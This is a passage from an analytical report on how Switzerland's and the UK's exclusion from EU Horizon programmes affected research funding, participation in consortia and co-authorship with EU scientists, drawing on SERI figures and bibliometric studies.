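In the open calls, SERI paid the Swiss partners in winning bids directly, as it had after 2014. It also paid researchers who had won an ERC grant at an EU university and then moved to a Swiss one. *Mehrwert der EU-Programme für die Schweiz* (Wirth, Haering and Leimgruber, 2025) describes the rules of these schemes in detail. The study draws on information from 46 experts, many of them from companies. Novartis paid for it, and it was written for scienceindustries, the association of Swiss chemical and pharmaceutical companies. The association campaigns for stable ties with the EU, so the study's general conclusions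 deserve some caution.

Swiss agencies designed substitutes for the closed calls. The SNSF offered Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants that followed the ERC's as closely as possible. Its Starting Grants paid up to CHF 1 million over five years for a project leader and a team. Innosuisse, the federal innovation agency, ran a Swiss Accelerator for young companies. These substitutes were slightly less generous to universities than EU grants. They added 15% for overheads such as buildings and administration, while the EU and SERI's direct funding added 25%, a difference of CHF 80,000 on research costs of CHF 800,000.

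*Beyond the Horizon* (Janta and Käser, 2024), a Swiss TPH commentary, also counts agreements with other countries' funders, such as Weave, among the remedies. Under Weave, researchers in two or three European countries write one joint proposal, one national funder assesses it, and each funder pays its own researchers. A Swiss team can lead a Weave project, but these projects are far smaller than Pillar II consortia. In its *European policy*, the SNSF treats Weave as part of its regular support for cooperation in Europe, so such schemes would probably have existed without the exclusion.

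The table shows how much the government made available, according to *Switzerland's participation in the EU programmes for research and innovation* (Bamert, Diener and Rusconi, 2024) and SERI's figures of October 2025.

| CHF million available | 2021–2023 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct funding of Swiss partners in open calls | 1,072 | 1,822 |
| Substitutes for closed parts of the programme | 779 | 829 |
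| Total | 1,851 | 2,651 |

Only CHF 50 million of the CHF 800 million added for 2024 went to the national replacement schemes, perhaps because the ERC was reopening to Swiss applicants by then.

Replacement funding reached researchers later than Switzerland would have paid its EU contribution. Swissinfo reported that federal research spending fell in 2021, mainly because payments to the Commission had stopped. SERI could pay a Swiss team only once its consortium had won a grant, and many teams applied to SERI long after that. SERI (2024) reported 1,144 participations and CHF 564 million in commitments by October 2023. Two years later the figures for the 2021–2024 calls were 2,269 and CHF 1,606 million. By 13 January 2026 they had grown to about 2,440 and CHF 1,724 million, even though the last of these calls had closed long before. Early counts therefore greatly understated Swiss participation.

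Demand eventually exceeded the budget. In June 2025 the Federal Council added CHF 75 million and introduced an order of priority for applications that SERI had not yet approved (SBFI, 2025; SBFI is SERI's German acronym). After the first exclusion, the government had money left over, partly because few projects had Swiss partners. This time Swiss teams were clearly joining far more projects. But the promise to pay every Swiss partner was less firm than it had seemed, and teams whose applications were still waiting in 2025 had already made commitments to their partners.

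### How many places Swiss teams kept

SERI's 2026 report gives annual averages for the 2021–2024 calls and for Horizon 2020. The third row of the table is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the 1,141 individual grants from the 4,967 Swiss participations in Horizon 2020 and dividing the rest by seven years.

| Annual average | Horizon 2020 | Calls of 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding (CHF million) | 434.6 | 431 |
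| All participations | 710 | 610 (open calls only) |
| Participations in joint projects | about 547 | about 610 |
| Consortia with a Swiss coordinator | about 40 | none allowed |

The fall from 710 to 610 participations a year reflects the closed calls. Nearly all the participations of 2021–2024 were in joint projects, and in joint projects alone Swiss participation rose by about 12%. But the average consortium also grew, from 12 partners to 16. If the number of projects had stayed the same, Swiss teams would have needed about 730 places a year to keep their share, and 610 is about 16% below that. This comparison is rough, because the number of projects probably did change, some joint calls were closed to the Swiss, and SERI's count is still incomplete. Swiss teams may have lost some ground, but far less than British teams, whose places in bids halved.

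Funding held up better than the number of participations. Swiss organisations received almost as much a year from joint projects alone as they had from the whole of Horizon 2020, including the ERC. The average participation rose from CHF 612,000 to about CHF 707,000. Inflation and larger projects may explain much of the increase. Swiss teams also had less reason to keep their budgets small, since their costs did not count against the EU money their partners were requesting.

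Types of institution fared very differently. The next table uses the October 2025 count, so the figures for 2021–2024 are about 7% too low.

| Participations per year | Horizon 2020 | Calls of 2021–2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 145 | 80 | −45% |
| ETH Zürich, EPFL and their four sister institutes | 184 | 124 | −33% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | 180 | 134 | −26% |
| Larger firms | 80 | 63 | −21% |
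| Non-profit organisations | 72 | 85 | +18% |
| Universities of applied sciences | 30 | 57 | +92% |

Participation fell most at universities and the federal institutes because they had won most of the individual grants. Universities of applied sciences, which work closely with industry, had won few of these grants, and their participation nearly doubled.

Swiss teams worked with partners from 133 countries in 2021–2024, compared with 136 in Horizon 2020. Germany remained the most frequent partner, with 1,310 joint projects, but Italy and Spain replaced France and the UK in second and third place. Italian and Spanish organisations had become the most active bidders in Europe by 2020, so the new ranking probably has more to do with who was bidding than with whom the Swiss preferred.

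One reason for this stability is that partners stay in touch after a project ends. In October 2025, SERI surveyed Swiss applicants to Horizon 2020. It found that 81% of collaborations in funded projects were definitely or very likely continuing, as were 62% of those whose bids had failed. Only about one in nine of the researchers contacted replied, and those who value EU projects were probably more likely to do so. Even if the true figures are lower, many Swiss teams entered 2021 with working relationships that did not depend on a new grant. But 73% of respondents had no consortium, or only part of one, before they began to prepare their bid, so most new teams form because of a call.

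### EPFL's invitations and the MSCA figures

In 2022 EPFL researchers were invited to join 130 Horizon Europe projects as partners, 20% fewer than the Horizon 2020 average, according to Science Business. Invitations to join MSCA networks fell by 64%. EPFL published these figures in early 2023, and the Swiss and British press quoted them more often than any others.

These figures count invitations at one institute in one year. The 130 must include many bids that failed, because an early count by EuroTech Universities found EPFL in only 41 funded collaborative projects and 6 MSCA doctoral networks. The earlier average of about 163 a year includes 2014 to 2016, when partners were already avoiding the Swiss, so the fall from the 2017–2020 level was probably larger. The count also appears to leave out projects that EPFL would have led.

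EPFL's funding did not fall at first. In Research Professional News (2023), EPFL estimated that the end of EU ties endangered 600 jobs, mostly those of doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians, but it had made no redundancies. Projects from Horizon 2020 were still running, and SERI was paying for new ones. EPFL warned that fewer invitations might reduce its funding from 2023 onwards. The national figures show no such fall, but EPFL's own funding could still have fallen.

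Elsewhere, partners seem to have been less cautious. Wirth and colleagues report that internal statistics at some universities and institutes, including Eawag, the federal water research institute, showed no significant fall in joint projects compared with Horizon 2020. EPFL may have lost more because it is strong in fields such as quantum technology, where the Commission closed calls. The timing of bids may also explain some of the difference. Several universities told Wirth and colleagues that consortia dropped them immediately after the EU's decision, and that they had to work their way back in with national money, "als Trittbrettfahrer" (as free riders). An institute could therefore have lost invitations in 2022 and recovered them by 2024.

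The other widely quoted figure is a 59% fall in Swiss involvement in MSCA applications between 2020 and 2021. Research Professional News took it from Commission data on the number of Swiss institutions in applications, as beneficiaries or partners. Involvement also fell by 25% for institutions in EU countries and by 26% for British ones, probably because the new programme's calls opened late. If Swiss involvement had fallen by 25% too, 75 of every 100 Swiss places would have remained, but only 41 did. The difference, 45% of the expected 75, is a better estimate of the effect of exclusion than 59%.

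Even this 45% is weak evidence of how partners behaved, because the count covers the whole MSCA, including the postdoctoral fellowships, which Swiss universities could no longer host. The UK was also outside the programme in 2021, but British universities could still apply, and their involvement fell no more than that of EU institutions. Most of the extra Swiss fall therefore probably came from the eligibility rules.

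EPFL's 64% is better evidence of caution, because Swiss institutes could still join doctoral networks with national money. The numbers are small, however, so a few networks more or less would change the percentage considerably. Networks may also have left out Swiss partners because, unlike other members, they could not hire doctoral students with EU money. The Swiss School of Public Health lost an entire doctoral programme, which had brought 50 students from abroad to Swiss universities with MSCA support. Janta and Käser write that it could not apply for an extension.

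### Newcomers and project leaders

The exclusion seems to have harmed researchers without European contacts much more than established teams. At the University of Applied Sciences and Arts of Western Switzerland, 10% of applicants for the government's direct funding had never received Horizon money, compared with an average of 30% during Horizon 2020, according to Dixon's 2025 Times Higher Education article, *Is the European horizon now clear for Swiss researchers?*

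This would mean two thirds fewer newcomers if the total number of applicants had stayed the same, but only about a third fewer if this university's participation grew as fast as that of universities of applied sciences overall, which nearly doubled. The pool of people without earlier Horizon money also shrinks as a programme goes on. The figure comes from a single university, but people who handled Swiss bids describe the same pattern. Janta and Käser write that the complicated rules discouraged researchers from joining an EU consortium for the first time. Wirth and colleagues found that younger researchers made less use of the replacement money because partners abroad did not yet know them well enough to invite them.

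The rules were awkward. Swiss TPH had to explain to each new consortium why an institute from a non-associated country was called an "associated partner". It could not view or edit the proposal on the EU's website, so the coordinator had to enter the institute's budget under "financial contributions". Eligibility varied between calls and deadlines. Janta and Käser report that researchers often spent a long time on bids they never submitted. A coordinator who had worked with the institute for ten years would probably put up with this, but one who had just met a Swiss researcher at a conference had little reason to.

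Swiss researchers also lost the chance to lead consortia. At the Horizon 2020 rate of about 40 a year, they would have led around 160 over the four years of the ban. Researchers who had already prepared a bid as coordinator had to hand it over to a partner in an EU country. Laure Ognois, the SNSF's head of international affairs, told Dixon that "leading puts you at another level". Project leaders also receive invitations to workshops and later bids, so the loss probably continues after the ban has ended. This longer-term loss is hard to measure because nobody can count the invitations researchers would otherwise have received.

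The SNSF's substitutes carried less prestige than ERC grants, as they had after 2014, and application numbers at ETH Zürich suggest how much this mattered. Its researchers submitted about 25% more applications for the ERC's 2025 Starting Grants than for the SNSF's version the year before. For the ERC's 2024 Advanced Grants, the first call to reopen to Switzerland, the increase was more than 36%. Some of these applicants may have been waiting for the ERC to reopen, so the increase may not last, and the two funders' eligibility rules may differ. Even so, a substantial number of researchers appear to have thought a long application was worthwhile only for an ERC grant.

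In SERI's interviews, six organisations with many Horizon 2020 projects said that national money made the exclusion manageable but could not replace full association. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, similarly concludes from national evaluations in five countries, including Switzerland, that the value of association lies less in financial returns than in networks, large projects, research facilities and a say in priorities. Using an economic model that SERI summarises, the consultancy Ecoplan estimates that Switzerland's GDP would be 0.18% lower in 2045 without association if the country spent the same amount on research. The result depends on the assumption that isolation makes Swiss research less efficient and less attractive, which four years of exclusion can only partly test.

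### Researchers and companies that left

Apart from the four ERC winners who moved abroad to keep their 2021 grants, the evidence on recruitment is mostly anecdotal. SwissCommunity, a website for Swiss citizens abroad, reported that the first researchers to leave had gone to France, Austria and Belgium. It also quoted Michael Hengartner, who heads the board that oversees ETH Zürich and EPFL, as saying that candidates for professorships at the two institutes were all asking about Switzerland's return to the programme.

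Researchers who decided against moving to Switzerland are harder to count. Luciana Vaccaro, president of the universities' association swissuniversities, told Dixon about ERC winners who had considered Switzerland but chose to go elsewhere to keep the grant. SERI would have paid them an equivalent sum, so money was probably not the reason. The documents that Wirth and colleagues reviewed include reports of candidates who withdrew and an estimate that 75% of Swiss universities felt less attractive as employers.

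University representatives in the interviews were less worried. They said that Swiss universities had remained attractive in the short term because they offered professors generous budgets and good facilities, and because candidates expected the exclusion to be temporary. If candidates had expected it to last, the same budgets might have persuaded fewer of them, so the Swiss case may not apply to countries facing a lasting exclusion.

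Two quantum companies responded by setting up in the EU. Ligentec, which grew out of EPFL, moved some of its research and development to France in 2022, partly because of the exclusion, according to EPFL. ID Quantique, based in Geneva, opened a branch in Vienna to keep its access to EU programmes. Neither company left Switzerland. Larger Swiss companies sometimes took part through their existing sites in EU countries. The Commission would count such participants as French or Austrian, for example, so participation figures exaggerate how far Swiss industry withdrew, but some of the jobs and skills did move.

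Quantum physicists could not get around the closed calls in the same way. The quantum physicist Philipp Treutlein of the University of Basel told SERI that his field became less involved in joint international work after a long period without access. "Trends like that can take hold quickly," he said. Swiss funding could do little to help, because the government could pay for a place in a consortium only if the EU let Swiss teams join.

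### African-led consortia

The exclusion had one unplanned good effect. Swiss TPH works with research institutes in sub-Saharan Africa on diseases such as malaria, and one of its main funders is EDCTP3, an EU partnership with African countries for clinical research. Under EDCTP3's rules, African institutes can receive EU money and lead projects, which Swiss institutes could no longer do.

Janta and Käser observed that African partners then began to bring Swiss TPH into consortia that the African partners led, reversing the usual roles. They describe the result as a more equal partnership and one of the few positive experiences of the exclusion. They give no count of such projects, and both work at Swiss TPH. They also stress that decades of joint work and training came first. This fits the general pattern, in which established partners found a way to continue collaborating while researchers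 without earlier ties did not.

As during the first exclusion, some consortia also valued the extra money that a Swiss team brought. Janta and Käser write that the institute was sometimes suddenly in great demand, but they worried that this could make Swiss organisations look questionable.

### The return

More than 6,000 people signed Stick to Science, a campaign for the UK and Switzerland to join Horizon Europe, but the programme reopened to Swiss researchers because of progress on the wider treaties between Switzerland and the EU. The two sides began new negotiations in March 2024, and Swiss researchers could apply for that year's ERC Advanced Grants. From January 2025 they could apply to almost all calls, including as project coordinators.

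This right was provisional during 2025. If the association agreement was not in force when the EU came to sign a grant, the Swiss team would become an associated partner again, the Swiss government would pay its costs, and a Swiss coordinator would have to give up the role. Inviting a Swiss team to lead a bid that spring was therefore a risk, which Switzerland and the EU removed by signing the agreement in November. Swiss partners also count again towards the minimum of three countries, according to the University of Bern's *EU Framework Programmes*.

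Some fields took longer to reopen. The EU refused Switzerland access to quantum and space research in early 2025 and granted it later, according to Zemp and Tanner (2025), who write for the Swiss foreign policy think tank foraus. The cybersecurity and semiconductor parts of the Digital Europe programme remain closed to Switzerland even though it is an associated country.

Individual grants recovered fastest, as in the UK. Swiss-based researchers made 80 successful ERC applications in 2025, worth about €160 million, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland successfully returns to Horizon Europe science programme*. The nearest comparison is the 66 Swiss-based winners in the 2021 calls, though the two counts may not cover the same types of grant. The SNSF's substitute schemes probably helped, since young researchers in Switzerland had kept writing similar applications every year. The ERC money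 equals about a quarter of the roughly CHF 600 million that Switzerland was due to pay for its participation, but judging the balance also requires counting money from the rest of the programme.

Results for consortia and the MSCA will take longer. The universities' association reports that Swiss researchers can coordinate European projects again, but most contracts for the 2025 awards were still unsigned when Swissinfo published its article. SERI plans to publish detailed figures on Swiss participation in Horizon Europe in the first half of 2027.

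### Swiss partners and their price

Euresearch's *Newsletter November 2026* (2026) reports that some Swiss researchers worried that association had made them less attractive as partners. They feared that Swiss salaries would make a consortium look too expensive and lead to lower scores and budget cuts.

The reason is that Swiss partners are now paid from the consortium's grant. Suppose the drought-warning consortium can ask for €6 million and its Swiss laboratory needs €600,000. In 2022 SERI would have paid the laboratory, and the other partners could have shared the full €6 million. In 2026 the laboratory's costs come out of the €6 million, so the others have a tenth less. If an equally good Austrian laboratory would do the work for €450,000, the coordinator has a reason to choose it that did not exist during the four years of the national scheme.

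Euresearch's legal and financial adviser, Micol Nantiat, calls the concerns about high Swiss salaries understandable but unfounded. She writes that several other participating countries also have high salaries and that assessors have never counted this as a weakness. Euresearch's job is to encourage Swiss participation, but she is probably right about the assessors. It is less clear how coordinators will react, and they choose their partners before any assessor sees the bid. After the Brexit vote, coordinators dropped British partners to avoid a penalty that does not seem to have existed. Only the proposal data for 2025 and 2026 will show whether they are now dropping Swiss partners because of cost.

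Swiss access could also be in question again soon. The research agreement remains part of the wider package of treaties with the EU, which will probably go to a referendum, perhaps in 2028. The right-wing Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, has called the package a "submission treaty". Both earlier exclusions began within the first five months of a new framework programme, before Switzerland had secured its place, and the next programme starts in 2028.

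## Joint papers: what co-authorship data show for both countries

The UK's share of places in EU bids halved between 2014 and 2020, and after 2021 Swiss universities lost most of their individual EU grants. British and Swiss scientists did not necessarily write fewer papers with EU colleagues as a result, because researchers can publish together without an EU grant and papers from old grants keep appearing for years. Published studies of the UK seem to contradict each other. Two researchers found that the EU lost ground among the UK's partners after the Brexit vote, while another found that links between the UK and western Europe held up. Much of the disagreement arises because they used different denominators.

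### The EU's share of British international papers

*UK's International Research Collaborations in the Post-Brexit Era* (Oldac, 2023) analysed 87,753 papers from 2010 to 2022, each with authors in the UK and at least one other country. *Global research collaborations of the United Kingdom in the post-Brexit era* (Oldac and Olivos, 2025) covered the same years with 85,070 papers.

The papers in the 2023 study come from Web of Science, a commercial index that contains relatively few papers in languages other than English. Oldac kept nine of the subject categories with many international papers. Categories such as astrophysics, where author lists can be extremely long, were excluded because one paper with authors in forty countries would count as a link with almost every region of the world, which was too likely to distort the results. This was sensible, but it removed some of the fields that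 depend most on large international teams. The sample is also small compared with British science as a whole. It contains about 6,500 papers a year, whereas the charts in DSIT's evaluation of Horizon 2020 put British output in biochemistry alone at roughly 11,000 to 15,000.

For each world region, Oldac estimated what proportion of the papers had a co-author there. The EU's proportion stayed about level until 2016, then fell, and fell further after the UK left in 2020. The proportion also fell for Australia and New Zealand, though by less, and rose for Asia, Latin America and much of Africa. Among papers with reported funding, the EU's proportion fell by 10%. Among papers without reported funding, it began to fall only after the UK had left.

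Oldac and Olivos write in *Reconfiguring UK research collaborations in the post-Brexit era* that the EU used to account for more than half of the UK's international output. East Asia's share rose from 12% before the Brexit vote to 17% in 2022, and papers with Chinese funding increased about sixfold. These shares are of the UK's international papers in nine fields, not of all British papers, and they do not show whether the number of joint papers with the EU rose or fell.

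Oldac's method probably makes the EU's decline look steeper than it was, because the estimates hold the number of authors constant. Papers have more authors than they used to, and a paper with ten authors is more likely to include someone in the EU than a paper with four. The actual share of papers with an EU co-author may therefore have fallen less than the estimated share.

The timing also counts against lost EU projects as the cause. Because papers appear years after funding bids, lost projects could not have reduced joint papers before about 2019, but the fall began soon after the vote. They are an especially poor explanation for the fall in funded papers, since researchers had usually won the money for those years earlier. Departing researchers are not a good explanation either, since those who keep publishing with former British colleagues raise the EU's share for a while. The early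 part of the fall more likely reflects faster growth in papers with other regions, or people no longer planning joint work that needed no grant. Oldac notes that the changes line up with the dates of Brexit but does not claim that Brexit caused them.

### First authors and citations

Oldac also counted first authors, who in many fields did most of the work. The proportion of international papers with a UK-based first author has been falling since 2010, six years before the vote, so the vote cannot have started the decline. The proportion fell faster among papers with reported funding. Papers led from the EU declined as a proportion after the vote, while papers led from East Asia increased. Oldac and Olivos think whoever brings the funding usually leads the paper. If so, the British decline may partly reflect other countries' growing research budgets.

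Oldac and Olivos's citation data are even weaker evidence of damage from Brexit. British papers have scored lower since the vote on an indicator that compares a paper's citations with the average for its field, and Oldac and Olivos suggest that weaker links with Europe may be one reason. However, scores also fell for purely domestic papers, which had no European partners to lose. DSIT's consultants saw the same trend across Europe and attributed it to the rapid growth of citations from countries such as China and India. They left citations out of their own analysis of trends for this reason.

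### A falling share with more joint papers

A partner's share of international papers can fall even while joint papers with that partner increase. The table shows how, with invented figures.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UK papers with a foreign co-author | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| UK papers with an EU co-author | 600 | 624 |
| EU share of the UK's international papers | 60% | 52% |
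| All papers from EU countries | 8,000 | 8,320 |
| UK share of EU papers | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| All UK papers | 2,000 | 2,200 |
| All papers in the network | 28,000 | 33,000 |
| Collaboration intensity | 1.07 | 1.17 |

British and EU scientists wrote 24 more papers together than before, but the EU's share of the UK's international papers fell by eight percentage points because the number of British papers with other regions grew faster. The share of EU papers with a British co-author was 7.5% in both years, and the collaboration intensity rose.

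The intensity in the last row is a stricter version of the measure described earlier. It comes from two further studies by Myroslava Hladchenko of the University of Antwerp, and it leaves papers with EU authors out of the comparison group:

intensity = (joint papers ÷ all EU papers) ÷ (UK papers without an EU author ÷ all papers without an EU author).

The UK's intensity with Europe compares how often British scientists appear on EU papers with how often they appear on everyone else's. In the example, the share of EU papers with a British author stays at 7.5%, while the share elsewhere falls from 7% to 6.4% because the rest of the world published many more papers without British authors. Fast growth in papers from a country with few British co-authors, such as China, can therefore raise the UK's intensity with Europe even if European scientists work with British ones as often as before.

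Oldac and Olivos studied collaboration from the UK's side and found that the EU has become less important to the UK relative to other regions. Hladchenko, who studied it from the EU's side, found that EU scientists did not stop working with British colleagues. The table shows that both findings can be true of the same papers.

### How strongly Europe still publishes with the UK

Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners*, calculated intensities from articles in Scopus, another commercial index, for 2000 to 2024. She separated the EU-14, the current members that joined before 2004, from the EU-13, which joined in 2004 or later. The table gives some of her model's estimates, where 1 is the level expected by chance.

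| Collaboration intensity | 2013 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-14 with the UK | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| EU-14 with one another | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| EU-14 with the US | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| EU-13 with the UK | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| EU-13 with the EU-14 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| EU-13 with the US | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The EU-14's co-authorship intensity with the UK rose by more than a third while coordinators halved the UK's share of places in grant bids. Hladchenko concludes that these links remained stable despite Brexit. Most EU-14 countries reached their highest intensity with the UK in 2023 or 2024. Part of this rise is general, since intensities with almost every partner went up over the period, perhaps for the arithmetical reason in the example.

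Comparing partners removes some of this general rise, and the UK's position then looks less secure. The EU-14's intensity with the UK grew by 0.03 a year from 2013 to 2021 and by less than 0.01 a year afterwards. At the earlier pace it would have reached about 0.99 in 2024, and the actual value was about 7% lower. After 2021, intensity among the EU-14 themselves kept growing at its earlier pace, and their intensity with the US grew about twice as fast as before. The EU-13's intensity with the UK did not grow after 2021, although it grew with the other partners in the table.

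The slowdown is suggestive and worth testing properly, but Hladchenko did not test whether it was larger than chance would produce. Her model has a separate trend from 2022 onwards, close to the start of the UK's exclusion, because she built it to study Russia's war against Ukraine. The 95% confidence interval for the EU-14 and the UK in 2024 runs from 0.59 to 1.26. Some of that width comes from differences between countries, which do not affect the comparison over time, but some comes from fitting a trend to only three years.

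### Two-country papers fell and larger ones did not

Hladchenko (2026), in *Bilateral and multilateral international scientific collaboration of EU member states*, found a clearer change when she separated papers by authors in exactly two countries from papers by authors in three or more. The intensity of two-country papers with the UK declined between 2016 and 2024, more for the EU-13 than for the EU-14. For papers with three or more countries, the EU-14's intensity with the UK was above 1 in 2016 and rose further, while the EU-13's fell but stayed above 1.

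This is nearly the opposite of what exclusion from EU programmes should do, since a British team that loses its place in a consortium should first disappear from papers with authors from many countries. Two-country papers more often grow out of personal ties, such as those of a German doctoral student in Leeds who keeps writing with her supervisor after returning home. If fewer young Europeans came to the UK after the vote, as some university staff reported, two-country papers are the ones that would decline.

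Something specific to the UK seems to have weakened its two-country links with the EU-14. Larger teams could produce the same pattern without any weakening of ties, since a paper that a British and a German group would once have written alone may now include a Spanish group, which moves it from one category to the other. But the trend towards larger teams affected other partners too, and Hladchenko found that the EU-14's two-country links with Norway, Switzerland, Brazil and China were strongest in 2022–2024. She found no such peak for the UK. Her single trend line for 2016 to 2024 cannot show whether the weakening happened before, during or after the exclusion.

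The growth in larger papers is also weaker evidence of a close relationship. A Dutch and a British group may appear on the same paper because both work with the same Spanish hospital, without having worked together directly. In the Scopus study, Hladchenko counts such a paper the same as one that two groups wrote together over three years.

In her work on disciplines, she found no substantial change in co-authorship with the UK after Brexit in any of the six broad fields. The 2024 computer science figures, from nine of the EU-14 countries, show how much the two kinds of paper differ.

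| Computer science papers of nine EU countries, 2024 | With a British author | With a Swiss author |
|---|---|---|
| Two-country papers | 3.5% to 9.1% | 1.1% to 5.5% |
| Papers with three or more countries | 23.8% to 32.7% | 7.7% to 15.2% |

These rates make sense only as shares of each country's two-country papers, or of its papers involving three or more countries, although Hladchenko defines them as percentages of all the country's papers in the field. Austria's two-country rates add up to about 85%, even without its papers with the EU's newer members. If they were shares of all Austrian papers, almost none could be purely Austrian. On the corrected reading, about one in four of these countries' computer science papers involving three or more countries had a British author in the year the UK returned to Horizon Europe.

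The co-authorship data also cast doubt on one result in the grant data. According to DSIT's appendices, Germany was the UK's most frequent partner country in Horizon 2020 projects from 2014 to 2017 but only tenth from 2018 to 2020. Such a fall should have noticeably reduced the number of British–German papers, yet Germany is one of Hladchenko's nine countries. The fall is also hard to reconcile with Germany ranking first over the whole programme, so a data error is more likely.

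### Why the databases differ

For the early 2000s, Hladchenko found up to 37% more two-country papers in OpenAlex, the free index she also used for the disciplines, than in Scopus, because many of these papers appear in journals that Scopus does not cover. By 2024 she found about 30% fewer in OpenAlex than in Scopus, because she kept only cited papers.

The years in which collaboration appears strongest depend on the database. The intensity of papers with three or more countries peaked mostly between 2016 and 2019 in Scopus, but many of the peaks in OpenAlex fall in 2023 and 2024. Papers by large teams tend to collect citations quickly, so the citation rule may favour well-connected groups in the latest years. An analyst using only Scopus might conclude that European collaboration was strongest before the exclusions of the 2020s, while one using only OpenAlex might conclude that it was strongest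 during them. Hladchenko describes the same trends for the UK in both databases, so the choice of database affects the British findings less than the overall ones.

### Did association keep the links alive?

The UK was not associated with Horizon Europe for the 2021, 2022 and 2023 calls, although Hladchenko suggests that links with the UK held up partly because it remained associated with Horizon 2020 and Horizon Europe. By SERI's dates, Switzerland was not associated with Horizon Europe from 2021 to 2024, but the same studies describe it as associated.

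The mistake affects the explanation more than the data on papers. Few papers published by 2024 can have come from the 2021–2023 calls, so nearly all the EU-funded papers in her data came from Horizon 2020 or earlier programmes, in which British organisations had full rights. Access to those programmes could well have supported the links she measured. But British places in Horizon 2020 bids fell by a third between 2014 and 2020, and continued access cannot explain why intensity rose over the same period.

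Long-standing personal networks, which Hladchenko also mentions, are a more likely explanation, as is the modest share of joint papers that depend on EU money. Swiss figures, given below, suggest that more than half of joint papers in science and engineering had no Horizon 2020 funding. The British guarantee could have protected work from the later calls, but hardly any papers from those calls had appeared by 2024. Hladchenko notes that Oldac and Olivos found reduced British engagement with the EU, but does not try to reconcile their results with hers.

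### British output in twenty fields

DSIT's consultants instead asked whether the UK published fewer papers of any kind because it participated less in Horizon 2020. They treated the 2016 vote as the start of the drop in participation.

One study counted British papers per year in OpenAlex for each of 20 fields and built a synthetic control for the UK from Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, matched to British output from 2008 to 2015. In many fields, the best match was Germany alone, so anything unusual in German science after 2016 would look like an effect on the UK.

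As in the grant comparisons, the control countries gained some of the places that British teams lost, which could exaggerate the British loss. Joint papers could understate it, because a British–German paper counts once for each country. If that paper is never written, both countries' lines fall and the gap between them does not change.

British output fell below that of the synthetic UK in biochemistry, chemistry, and earth and planetary science, but rose above it in computer science, engineering, materials science and physics. The consultants found no substantial difference in the other 13 fields. The British lead in the four stronger fields began before 2016, so lower participation in Horizon 2020 cannot have started it.

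It is unclear whether the three falls are statistically significant. The appendix says they are not and could well be due to chance. A note beside later graphs says that only the fields in the main graphs, which include these three, had significant results. DSIT's executive summary lists the three fields as exceptions to its finding of no significant effect, while the body of the same report calls the whole analysis inconclusive. The appendix gives the most detailed account, so the falls are best treated as possible but unproven. The consultants also acknowledge that in most fields with significant differences, the British and synthetic lines had not matched closely before 2016. They tried adding figures on university research spending and government research budgets only for chemistry, where it made little difference.

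Dependence on EU money does not explain the pattern well. Chemistry departments received 23% of their research income from EU sources in 2014/15, which fits a loss in that field. But computing departments received 30%, and British computer science gained. The consultants suggest that computer scientists and engineers may have found other funders.

Horizon 2020 also supported too few British papers for a moderate drop in participation to be visible in most national totals. DSIT traced 40,136 papers with a British author to Horizon 2020 projects. Of these, 9% were in biochemistry, or about 360 a year over ten years, which is about 3% of British output in the field. The consultants could find in OpenAlex only 58% of the papers from projects with British participants, so the true share may be nearer 5%. If a third of those papers had disappeared, British biochemistry output would have fallen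 by between 1% and 2%, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. The consultants noticed a sharp fall in British chemistry papers and recommended a separate investigation. Any fall larger than this calculation allows would need some other cause.

The number of papers does not measure collaboration. A chemist in Bristol who loses a partner in Lyon may write just as many papers with someone in Leeds. The consultants had already separated out British papers with foreign co-authors to compare citations, so they could have applied the same method to joint papers. They found that British papers from Horizon 2020 were cited more than other papers by the same authors, and more than other British papers with foreign co-authors. Some of this advantage probably comes from selection, since researchers take their best ideas to the most competitive funders. Still, the comparison suggests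 that losing an EU project may reduce the quality of the UK's papers more than their number.

### How much Swiss papers depended on Horizon 2020

About a third of Swiss publications are co-written with scientists in the EU, according to *How challenging is Switzerland’s non-association with Horizon Europe?*, an analysis by Filimonovic, Niggli and Rutzer from the University of Basel. Rutzer used Scopus to calculate the share of Swiss papers with Horizon 2020 funding. *Switzerland’s non-association to Horizon Europe could hit STEM subjects hard* (Science|Business, 2023) reports that share as 15% in science, technology and engineering, and under 5% in medicine, economics, the social sciences and the humanities.

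Together these figures allow a rough estimate of how many joint papers depended on the programme. If a third of papers in every field had an EU co-author, and every paper with Horizon 2020 money was among them, the programme would have supported about 45% of joint papers in science and engineering and less than 15% in medicine. The true proportions are probably lower, since an ERC winner in Zürich can publish with Swiss colleagues alone. Joint papers are also likely to be more common in physics than in the average field, which would lower the figure for science further.

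The estimate leaves out indirect effects. Two groups that met in a Horizon 2020 project may keep publishing together for ten years with national funding, and their later papers do not acknowledge the EU. Rutzer expected the exclusion to affect fields unevenly, but cautioned that the Swiss replacement schemes would soften the effect, because researchers were not going "from full Horizon 2020 funding to zero funding".

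### Swiss joint papers after 2021

Official statistics cover little of the second exclusion. SERI's bibliometric reports break down Swiss publication partnerships by region of the world, but the latest, *Scientific publications in Switzerland, 2008‒2022*, covers only the exclusion's first two years. SERI's impact report of June 2026 examines cooperation networks, but only for Horizon 2020.

The best evidence for the later years comes from Hladchenko. The EU-14's two-country links with Switzerland peaked in 2022–2024, in the middle of the exclusion. In 2024, researchers in Austria, France, Germany and Italy all wrote with Swiss colleagues more often than the countries' sizes would predict, both in two-country papers and in papers involving more countries. Hladchenko treated Switzerland as associated throughout, so she did not comment on the surprising timing.

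In the 2010 to 2024 comparison, Swiss two-country links were stronger a few years after Switzerland's return in 2017 than at any time just before the dispute of 2014. Any harm the partial exclusion did to these links therefore did not last. The peak does not show that the second exclusion was harmless, since most of these papers must have come from work that began before 2021. Norway, which was associated throughout, peaked in the same years. However, peak years do not show how much the links grew, and Swiss links may have grown more slowly than Norwegian ones.

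### What papers published by 2024 can reveal

The first joint paper usually appears more than two and a half years after the bid, and this lag determines which events each study can test.

| Event | First missing papers expected | Oldac and Olivos (to 2022) | Hladchenko (to 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Swiss exclusion, 2014–2016 | about 2017 | not covered | about eight years |
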